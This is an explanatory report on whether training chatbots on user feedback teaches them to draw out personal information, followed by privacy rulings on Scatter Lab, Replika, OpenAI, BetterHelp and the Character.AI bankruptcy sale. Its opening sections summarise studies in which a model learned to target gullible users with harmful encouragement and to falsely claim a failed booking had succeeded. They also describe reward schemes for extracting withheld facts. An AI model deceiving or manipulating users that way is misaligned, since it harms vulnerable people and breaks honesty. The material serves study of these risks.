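In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do harmful things, such as taking drugs, and approved when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to encourage them.

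The researchers then made only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

The formula from the earlier illustration helps to explain this, because it applies separately to each kind of conversation. Suppose a personal question raises the reward only with very lonely people, who make up 2% of users. The model would ask them such questions in 65% of its replies and still ask everyone else in 20%. The average would be

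0.02 × 65% + 0.98 × 20% = 20.9%

A company that tracked only the average would see almost no change.

Another test came closer to elicitation. Simulated users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they gave poor feedback when the chatbot admitted this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking for more information. Training thus produced questions that didn't help the user, but their purpose was to avoid admitting the failure, and the experiment didn't measure what users revealed.

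Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward manipulation. Their results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of such users, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for prying.

### A system rewarded for getting information

A company can also reward a chatbot directly for obtaining information. In *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built PROCHATIP, a customer-service chatbot that answers questions while trying to learn something useful to the business. In their example, a commodity exchange's chatbot asks a customer about iron ore inventories.

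A language model writes PROCHATIP's replies, and a much smaller model decides at each turn whether to ask for the target information. The small model first learned from 600 synthetic conversations that illustrated good and bad moments to ask. It then practised on simulated users and received these rewards:

| The chatbot's choice | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The user gives the information | +2.0 |
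| Ask | The user refuses or gets annoyed | −1.0 |
| Ask | The question leads nowhere, but the user doesn't refuse | −0.2 |
| Wait | The user has just refused | +1.5 |
| Wait | The last question led nowhere | +0.3 |
| Wait | The chatbot also waited on the previous turn | −2.0 |

The penalty for a refusal is meant to discourage intrusive questions, but the chatbot still earns more by asking a question that annoys the user and then backing off than by leaving the user alone. If it asks, gets a refusal and then waits, it earns −1.0 + 1.5 = +0.5. If it waits at the start of the conversation and then waits again, it earns 0 − 2.0 = −2.0.

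Huang and colleagues compared PROCHATIP with chatbots that were told to get the same information but had no special training. When GPT-4o mini wrote the replies, PROCHATIP got the information in 87% of conversations and the best of the others did in 86%. But users rejected or ignored only 25% of PROCHATIP's questions, compared with 50%, and its conversations were shorter. With a weaker language model, the gap in getting information was wider, at 74% to 61%. A chatbot that wasn't told to ask never got the information.

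The researchers also trained versions without one of the two stages, which allows a direct comparison between imitation and reward. These are the results on the simpler of their two sets of financial questions, again with GPT-4o mini:

| Training | Conversations in which it got the information | Questions users rejected or ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 65% | 21% |
| Reward only | 81% | 64% |
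| Imitation, then reward | 81% | 35% |

Adding the reward made the chatbot more successful but also more intrusive. The examples taught it when to hold back. When trained with the reward but without the examples, it asked aggressively and got no more information.

These were commercial facts, and the researchers made sure the simulated user always knew the answer. Only six people took part in the human tests, playing customers with questions they had been given. Huang and colleagues calculated the 24% improvement in "user satisfaction" from how naturally the questions fitted the conversation and how often users accepted them, not by asking people how satisfied they were.

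They strongly condemn using such methods to collect private data. The reward rules would work the same way if the target were a person's marital problems, though people might refuse more often.

### Rewards for withheld facts, better guesses and self-disclosure

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, set out to obtain facts that people know but would rather hide. Their system plays a lawyer and learns which of several questioning styles to use at each turn, including one that points out gaps in the person's story. The researchers took the facts from 1,000 Chinese criminal cases and had a language model play the defendant, telling it to avoid revealing unfavourable facts.

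The reward is the share of the remaining gap that a question closes:

reward = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

Reducing the gap from 0.8 to 0.6 earns the same reward, 0.25, as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.15. The system therefore has as much incentive to pursue the last few facts as the first ones. This is useful to a lawyer preparing a defence, but worrying in a companion chatbot.

By the end of the conversations, the trained system did better than any fixed questioning style. But its score measures how closely the collected statements match true facts, not what share of the facts it found. The study also didn't involve real people with something to hide.

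Wang and colleagues could calculate this reward because they had case files that told them the hidden facts in advance. A provider has no such files on its users, but a long log of a user's disclosures might serve the same purpose, because people sometimes reveal things months after first avoiding them. No provider is known to use logs in this way. PROCHATIP's reward doesn't require knowing the hidden facts, because the user's next message shows whether the question worked.

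Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model for a more benign purpose, teaching simulated students. Some students preferred hands-on activities and others preferred to be told things. A separate model guessed the student's preference after every turn, and the teaching model earned a reward when that guess improved. It learned to ask about the preference in its first message. A language model judged its lessons better tailored than those of an ordinarily trained teaching model in 75% of comparisons.

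A small change to this reward had a large effect on the length of conversations. Suppose the guess starts at 50%, or chance, and reaches 90% after one question. If the reward is the improvement, the teacher receives 0.4 in total, however long the lesson lasts. If the reward is instead the amount by which the guess exceeds chance at each turn, ten turns at 90% give 10 × 0.4 = 4.0. The teacher trained on the per-turn reward learned to prolong its lessons, which made them worse, while rewarding improvement avoided the problem.

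The system that comes nearest to rewarding intimate talk conducts university surveys. Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, score each answer as

0.20 × length + 0.20 × self-disclosure + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × specific detail

and the chatbot's reward is the change in this score from one answer to the next. Self-disclosure here means the number of first-person words, up to three. "I think I know what I want" gets full marks for it, while "My test came back positive" gets a third.

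AURA is also the only one of these four information-seeking systems that started from real conversations. The researchers used 96 chats, in which people at the University of Missouri discussed campus life with an earlier survey chatbot, to estimate which type of question would most improve an answer. AURA adjusted these estimates during each new conversation and discarded the adjustments afterwards, so it carried nothing from one person to the next.

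In tests, AURA asked for specific examples 63% less often than the earlier chatbot and thanked or affirmed people about ten times as often. This suggests that a system rewarded partly for disclosure may learn to express more sympathy and ask fewer questions. If so, counting its questions would miss the change.

The evidence is weak, though. The initial estimate for affirming people came from only four exchanges, and the tests used simulated students. AURA's scores improved by 0.076 more than the earlier chatbot's on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but Tang and Shang compared three versions of AURA with the earlier chatbot, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

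### Reasons training might not make chatbots pry

Personal questions often help the person who answers them. If training raised the share of replies containing them from 20% to 65% because they improved the chatbot's later answers, users might be glad. The concern is with questions whose answers the chatbot doesn't need.

Wan and colleagues built a second task that could help to separate the questions a chatbot needs to ask from those it doesn't. An adviser recommends exercise to simulated users. Each user has 20 characteristics, including age, job, finances and injuries, but only five affect which recommendation is right. A chatbot that asks about the other 15 is collecting information for some reason other than choosing the right exercise.

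Users may also punish intrusive questions. The direct chatbot in the 2025 trial made some people uncomfortable, and in a real product they might have pressed thumbs-down or left. Ordinary training is biased against questions too because, as Wan and colleagues note, it typically rates one reply at a time. A question that delays the answer may therefore get a poor rating even if it leads to a much better answer three messages later.

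Designers can build restraint into the reward, as Huang and colleagues tried to do. But even with its penalty for refusals, PROCHATIP could get a higher reward by asking an unwelcome question and backing off than by staying quiet. In the curiosity experiments, a better reward formula removed the incentive to prolong the conversation. Designers can fix such flaws only after noticing them, which is harder when the reward comes from the hearts users give and nobody has written a rule about questions.

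Safety training might suppress prying as well. OpenAI's main reward signal apparently restrained flattery until the other changes weakened that signal. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into their training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. These measures targeted plainly harmful behaviour. Most safety filters would allow a gentle question about someone's marriage, and they usually should.

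### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have compared how much a deployed chatbot prompts users for personal information before and after its provider trained it on logs of real disclosures. Without such a comparison, it remains unproven that training on private conversations has taught any commercial chatbot to ask for more.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a closely related study, examined personalisation over repeated conversations. People whose chatbot used memory did not report disclosing more than a comparison group, but a count of what they revealed suggested that they may have done so. Self-reports may therefore be unreliable here. However, memory changes what a model reads, and the study didn't test the effect of training.

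*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared how models reply to equally personal messages from simulated users who had been making small talk until then or had been confiding for several turns. The earlier disclosures affected the replies, particularly whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of things, and much of the effect lasted for several turns after the user went back to small talk. For several behaviours, models differed most consistently from human supporters when people drew back from confiding.

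A provider could use the same method to compare a model before and after training on chats. It could give both versions identical conversations, including some where the user tries to change the subject, and count the personal questions each version asks that the request didn't require. To catch the quieter approach that AURA learned, the provider would also have to compare how much real users reveal to each version. Meta and OpenAI already test new models on groups of users before a full release, so they could make that comparison without a new kind of test.

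## What regulators and courts have decided

Regulators can demand internal records that outside researchers never see, and several have investigated companies that hold private conversations. Their decisions deal mainly with what companies told people, whether they checked users' ages, and who else received the data. No regulator appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot drew out more personal information than the service needed.

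### Scatter Lab and the messages behind Iruda

In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, the maker of a companion chatbot called Iruda. Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed conversations that people submitted from the messaging service KakaoTalk and told them how a partner or friend felt about them. The company used these messages to build Iruda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted over 750,000 users in less than a month.

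The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises the commission's findings. Scatter Lab trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database and drew Iruda's replies from it, so someone chatting with Iruda could receive a sentence that a woman had written to her boyfriend.

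Scatter Lab relied on terms mentioning "New Service Development", which people accepted when they logged in to the apps. The commission decided that this wasn't explicit consent, because users couldn't have guessed from the phrase that their messages would go into a chatbot. It also found the reply database unlawful because Scatter Lab hadn't pseudonymised the messages by replacing details that identify people (Shin & Kim, *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점*, 2021). For over a year, the company had also published 1,431 of the messages with its models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These messages included 22 first names and 34 locations.

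The commission found eight violations and ordered corrections, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The fine of 103.3 million won ($92,900) was about 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users.

Private claims could cost far more. In June 2025, a Seoul court ruled for users who had sued. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected two defences: that the company had pseudonymised the data well enough, and that training was scientific research, which doesn't require consent. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person. If all 600,000 users received the lowest award, the total would be

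600,000 × 100,000 won = 60 billion won,

or about 580 times the regulator's penalty. But the court's order covers only the people who sued, and Scatter Lab appealed, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

The Korean decisions are strong precedents against vague clauses, but they would be harder to use against today's large assistants, since most of their privacy policies mention model training explicitly. A clearer notice also wouldn't have solved the lack of consent from the other person in each KakaoTalk conversation, who may never have used either app. The person who uploaded the conversation couldn't consent on their behalf.

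### The fine on Replika's maker

Luka, the company behind Replika, had to explain to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, how it trained on chats. Its explanation appears in the Garante's decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

Replika users could mark a message with a reaction such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Luka collected these reactions and ratings along with "snippets", small parts of the conversation that gave them context. Luka said it removed names, addresses and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets and used the result to train its model further. A model could learn from such data that personal questions please people, but the decision contains no evidence that Replika's did.

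Luka gave "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training. This basis lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh its reasons. Luka also said it used no personal data for training, because it had de-identified the chat snippets. But de-identifying a snippet of a private chat is itself a use of personal data, so Luka needed a legal basis for at least that step.

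Luka also argued that it didn't collect special category data, because users shared sensitive details spontaneously and had thereby given explicit consent. By that reasoning, anyone who mentions an illness to a chatbot has agreed to the company's use of that information. It is also doubtful that users share such details spontaneously if the chatbot asks for them. When Rauh and colleagues tested Replika for their 2026 study, it asked new users about their desires and mental health during sign-up.

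The Garante didn't decide that point. It judged Luka's practices as they stood on 2 February 2023, when it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Luka's privacy policy listed a few general legal bases without connecting them to particular uses, and gave none for training. An internal assessment mentioned legitimate interest, but it was undated and didn't weigh the company's interest against users' rights. The Garante therefore found that Luka had failed to identify its legal bases. It also found the privacy policy unclear and incomplete, and objected that the app had no age check, even when users made clear they were children.

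The Garante privacy announced a €5 million fine against Luka and a new inquiry into how the company had trained the model. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, attributes the fine partly to an "insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data". That goes further than the decision, which left whether Luka had a valid legal basis for training to the separate inquiry.

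By the time of the decision, Luka had already listed the missing legal bases in a new privacy policy, and the Garante required nothing more on that point. A company can therefore correct this kind of breach by rewriting its privacy policy, without changing what it trains on. The remaining orders concerned the rest of the policy, which was still only in English, and the age checks. Children could get in with a false date of birth, then enter the real one in their profile and keep using the app. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

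### Italy's annulled fine on OpenAI

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign about ChatGPT. The Garante alleged that OpenAI had started training ChatGPT's models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had not checked users' ages. It also accused the company of failing to notify it of a breach in March 2023. The breach let some users see the titles of other people's chats, according to PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

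On 18 March 2026, the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal annulled the entire order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, because the wrong country's authority had issued it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads any case that affects people across the EU. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. The Garante opened its case in January 2024, but on 15 February the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland then.

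The Garante had argued that Ireland should handle only continuing violations, leaving Italy to punish those that had already ended. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The deciding fact was that the Garante had not reached a final decision before the Irish authority took over.

Luka had tried a similar defence, saying it had staff in the Netherlands. It didn't name a Dutch company or provide any documents, so the Garante kept that case.

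The Court of Rome ruled on procedural grounds and never examined whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) describes the ruling as a defeat on the merits in practice, which is true of the fine. The Garante had already sent Ireland its files on the continuing violations. The ruling does create an awkward incentive, because a foreign company under investigation can move its case to another authority by opening a European office before the first one finishes. Disputes over which authority has jurisdiction may also slow responses to practices that affect all of Europe, such as the tracker leaks that Spain's authority wanted to raise with its counterparts.

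### European rules on sensitive data and reuse

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires a company to collect personal data for specific purposes and bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with them. To use the data for a new purpose without fresh consent or a law that allows it, the company has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how people came to share the data, how sensitive it is, how the new use could affect those people and what safeguards apply.

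The provider collected the message about the failing marriage to answer it. Using it to train a model is a further purpose, and using it a week later to choose an ad for a removals firm is arguably even less closely connected. The sensitivity of the message counts against both uses, though removing the woman's name helps to justify them. A provider can avoid much of this test by announcing from the start that it will train on chats, as providers of the large assistants now generally do, but it still needs a valid legal basis.

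The GDPR has stricter rules for special category data, and bans its use unless one of a list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of those exceptions. The most obvious one for a chatbot company to use is explicit consent.

Europe's highest court has interpreted this ban broadly. In 2022 it ruled that the ban also covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. The ban applies whether the sensitive fact concerns the user or someone else. The woman's message may contain special category data about her husband as well as herself, and her explicit consent wouldn't count as his. In 2024 the court added that Meta could not use all the data it held for targeted ads without limits on the data's age or type.

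None of these rulings concerned a chatbot. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board issued the main European guidance on AI models. The Board accepted that legitimate interest could sometimes justify training on personal data, but it expressly left out special category data and the question of when a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Those two subjects matter most for intimate chats.

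In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Another would create an exception for special category data that remains in training material despite a company's efforts to avoid it. The company would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments to become law.

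The second exception suits text copied from the web better than it suits intimate chats. A company that copies millions of web pages may collect someone's diagnosis by accident, but the operator of a companion app that asks users how they have been feeling could hardly claim it tried to avoid collecting information about their mental health.

### The FTC's questions to seven companies

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies mostly on a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can act fairly easily when a company breaks a promise, but it has a weaker case when the privacy policy openly permits what the company is doing.

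In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the companies have to answer them.

Several questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* relate to incentives. Each company must describe every way it makes or plans to make money from its companion products, including the "use, sharing, or sale of User data". It must disclose any link it has drawn between revenue and how much people use the product, explain its plans to make people chat more often or for longer, and supply the related documents, including presentations to investors. Other questions cover training, memory and chat history.

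The FTC also demanded monthly figures for the length of chats, including the 95th percentile, which only 5% of chats exceed. The 95th percentile is useful because an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. But the list of usage figures doesn't include counts of disclosures or personal questions, so a company could supply every figure on it without having measured whether its chatbot draws out personal information.

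The FTC had not yet published its report as of June 2026, according to MLex (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the study would inform enforcement but signalled that the agency would be cautious at first. Three months later, Deutscher (2026) wrote that the FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest providers, over potential consumer risks. Such an investigation could cover much more than chat data, and it isn't a finding against either company.

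### BetterHelp and the use of counselling data for ads

The FTC's 2023 case against BetterHelp, the online counselling company, shows what the agency can do when a company breaks a promise. People who wanted a counsellor first filled in a questionnaire that covered, among other things, whether they had been in therapy before. BetterHelp promised them their answers would stay private between them and their counsellor.

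According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp gave Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest email addresses, IP addresses and some information from the questionnaire for advertising. It uploaded more than seven million email addresses to Facebook, which matched over four million of them to its own users and could thus identify those users as people seeking counselling. BetterHelp also had Facebook look for people similar to those who had been in therapy, to show them BetterHelp's ads.

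BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, but the FTC pointed out that the hashing was never meant to hide people's identities from Facebook. Hashing works in much the same way in chatbot trackers and advertisers' customer lists.

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and said its practices were standard in the industry. The settlement banned it from sharing health data for advertising and required people's express consent for other kinds of sharing. The FTC thus did not treat consent as enough to justify sharing health data for advertising, at least by a company that had already misled people.

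The FTC's main complaint against BetterHelp was that it broke its promises and shared data without consent, and the case didn't concern what people said in counselling sessions. A chatbot company that chooses ads itself, tells users so and gives advertisers no chats is in a much stronger legal position. A therapist character that promises confidentiality is closer to BetterHelp's questionnaire, though the FTC would have to decide whether a character's words count as the company's promise.

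### Orders to destroy models

Deleting a chat does not change models already trained on it, so the FTC has sometimes ordered model deletion, which requires a company to destroy a model it built on data it had no right to use.

| Company and year | Data | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' profiles, collected through a personality quiz | The data and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
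| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos stored in a consumer app | Face recognition models developed with them |
| WW International, 2022 | Data from children using a weight-loss app | The data collected illegally and algorithms derived from it |
| Ring, 2023 | Videos from customers' homes | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |

The Everalbum case is the closest parallel to training on chats. People stored family photos in the company's app, and the company used them to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. It had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them.

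The FTC also acted against Amazon, which agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and had failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The settlement barred Amazon from creating or improving its products with recordings that people had asked it to delete. This keeps the data out of future models, but it is a milder remedy than requiring a company to delete an existing model.

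Model deletion could deter companies much more than fines have, because retraining a large language model can cost far more than BetterHelp had to pay. But that expense also makes regulators less likely to order deletion. If a provider had misused 1% of the chats in its training data, deleting the model would also erase what it had learned from all the other data, and hundreds of millions of people might lose a service they rely on.

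The remedy is also largely untested in court, because the FTC has obtained it mainly through settlements. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that European authorities could also, in some cases, order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. No regulator is known to have ordered a large assistant provider to do this because of users' chats.

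### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, including many who are thinking about suicide. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a customer service software company that the charity had founded and partly owned. Loris used what it learned from the conversations to help companies' support staff deal with customers more sympathetically.

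Crisis Text Line said that it removed identifying details before sharing the data and that its terms of service disclosed the arrangement. People received a link to those terms when they first texted. Few people considering suicide will read a legal document before asking for help, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they agreed to help build commercial software.

The charity ended the arrangement within days of the report and asked Loris to delete the data. danah boyd, a technology researcher on its board, wrote that sharing the data had been wrong. No regulator announced a penalty.

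The outcome is little evidence of whether the arrangement was legal. The FTC has limited power over genuine charities, and the terms had mentioned the sharing, so deception would have been harder to prove. Press coverage succeeded because the charity depends on the trust of donors, volunteers and the people who text it. A company in financial trouble may have less reason to care about its reputation.

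### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

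SB 243 doesn't restrict training on chats, the use of chats to choose ads, or the number of personal questions a companion may ask. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Because the provision concerned engagement, it would have only indirectly limited how much personal information companions draw out.

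New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and has similar requirements for reminders and for responses to self-harm. Mills lists Connecticut's newer SB 5 alongside the California and New York laws, and says they address disclosure gaps, self-harm and the protection of minors. California's SB 300, a bill that passed an Assembly committee in August 2026, included measures against manipulative ways of keeping people engaged.

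Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine does little to protect their privacy, since many people confide in a companion chatbot because it is a machine. A reminder about who stores the conversation would be more relevant, but these laws don't require one when a user shares something personal.

Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, goes further on advertising but covers only mental health chatbots. A company may not use a person's messages to decide whether to show them an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, with a narrow exception for ads for the chatbot itself. It also may not sell the messages, and can share them only in limited circumstances. The law doesn't ban training on them, and it doesn't protect someone who describes their depression to a general assistant unless that assistant meets the law's definition of a mental health chatbot.

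Some states have broader privacy laws that partly fill the gaps in companion chatbot laws. California lets people limit certain uses of sensitive data, and Washington requires consent to collect health data that a requested service doesn't need. More rules may follow. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned that conflicting rules could make compliance difficult without protecting children.

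### Whether clear notice is enough

The commission that fined Scatter Lab objected to a vague clause. Its chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said the case made clear that companies must inform people and get their explicit consent. On this view, a company could have trained on the same messages if it had explained its plans properly and people had explicitly agreed.

There are good reasons to accept consent from users who are attached to a chatbot. Adults make serious decisions while they are in love or grieving, and the law usually respects those decisions. Some people would gladly contribute their chats to improve a companion that had helped them. If attachment made consent invalid, companies would have to work out which users were attached, probably by analysing their private conversations. Ambrose similarly prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents to blanket bans, though she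 is writing about children's safety, not training.

Zhan and colleagues think that consent has to take account of emotional dependence and of how hard training is to undo. They cite research in which people gave less weight to privacy and disclosed more as they became more attached to an AI partner. The GDPR offers some support, since it requires that consent be freely given and that people be able to refuse without suffering for it. Refusing is hard for someone who would lose a companion they regard as a spouse.

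The research shows that attached users disclose more, but not that they can't decide about training. Other users in the same literature remained wary or chose carefully what to share. A better test would be to ask people whether they agree to training when they sign up and again six months later, then compare those who became attached with those who didn't. If the attached users agreed more often without understanding the terms any better, the case against relying on their consent would be much stronger.

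Christakis objects that chatbots keep inviting the disclosures that privacy warnings discourage. His objection also applies to people with no attachment to a chatbot. Two American law professors, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, made a related argument in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019). They think online consent works best when companies ask for it rarely, when people can easily picture the possible harm and when they have a reason to take the request seriously. A setting that controls whether chats are used for training may meet the first condition, but few people can picture what might happen if a model learns from their chats.

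Users' dependence on a companion seems a better argument against one-time consent at registration than against consent in general. A company could ask again after several months, when users know what they have been sharing. It should ask on a separate screen, because an attached user would find it hard to refuse a request from the companion itself.

Lawmakers and regulators can also ban a use without deciding who is capable of agreeing to it. Utah did this for ads based on what people tell mental health chatbots, and the FTC did it for BetterHelp. The GDPR allows the EU and its member states to ban particular uses of special category data even when people explicitly consent. A ban would prevent some people from agreeing to a use they fully understood, but it would also protect people who appear in someone else's chat, such as the woman's husband, whom no company has asked for consent.

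## The sale of Character.AI and its users' chats

After a user accepts one provider's terms, a different company may end up holding the chats. Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell almost everything it owned, including its users' conversations. The case has produced unusually detailed public records because a bankrupt company has to tell the court what it is selling and on what terms.

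The company filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a business keep running while it deals with its debts. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear", which means that, as far as the law allows, the buyer doesn't take on old debts and claims.

### The filing and the states' first conditions

Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It also faced government investigations and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards self-harm and suicide. Its banker blamed this legal trouble for the lack of interest in the company, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. Disney offered $20 million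 for a licence to some of the technology but didn't want the app.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would expect of any buyer of the app or its data. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of their nine conditions. A buyer would need effective age checks and would have to remove characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It could train models on chats only in ways users had agreed to. If a user refused ad tracking, the buyer would have to apply that choice to the user's whole account, not just one device.

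The states took their count of the people affected from a complaint by Kentucky. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the complaint used the company's own records, which showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, including about 2.1 million belonging to people who had said they were under 18. The states suspected that the company treated many other children's accounts as adult accounts.

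### The dispute over a privacy ombudsman

Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy promised not to pass on personal information can sell that information if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise it needs the court's approval, which can come only after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on how the sale would affect people's privacy. The wording of Character.AI's policy therefore mattered a great deal.

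According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. If it did, the rule didn't require an ombudsman. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, disagreed and asked for one on 27 October. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" because it suggested the company could sell at least some users' chat histories. The office also pointed out that a character had promised a user confidentiality.

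The Trustee's office also wanted the company to put earlier versions of the policy on record and explain how it had told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). This request is sensible because users who joined in 2023 may have accepted different promises from those who joined in 2026, and a court can't tell whether a sale is consistent with those promises by reading only the latest version.

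At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November, according to a list of court filings in Jones (2026), *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. That was 13 days before the auction.

Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it could establish how the company had built its models and whether the company had a right to the data. The main objection is that, at the reported rate of loss, a two-month pause would have cost $16 million to $18 million, when the only disclosed bid for the app was $10 million in cash. A long enough delay might have left no working app to sell. But the company had chosen a timetable that gave the ombudsman very little time, even though millions of people's conversations were at stake.

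### The opening bid and its contract

That $10 million bid came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The company named it lead bidder the next day, making its offer the price that others have to beat. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company first asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. The company later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

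Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, reports that the assets in the bid included account information, chat content, all the AI models, advertising and analytics data, and the accounts through which the app earned money from other companies' ads. The chats came with each user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score for users the company had flagged.

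Jones also lists training datasets among the assets offered for sale or licence. According to the states' filings, Character.AI assured the bidder that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied.

The data for sale also included records of users' consents, ad opt-outs and age checks. These records would give a buyer much of the information it needed to honour users' earlier choices, but the contract signed on 16 November didn't require the buyer to do so.

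*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms of the sale. Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent and its treatment of minors, but these lapsed when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the time after that. The contract depended on a court order that let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order had to free the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots, and it couldn't impose duties the buyer hadn't accepted.

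### The two legal positions

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the judge to reject these terms and the bidder. They argued that any sale should exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and include conditions to protect users. Jones dates their filing to 20 November, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) dates it to 23 November.

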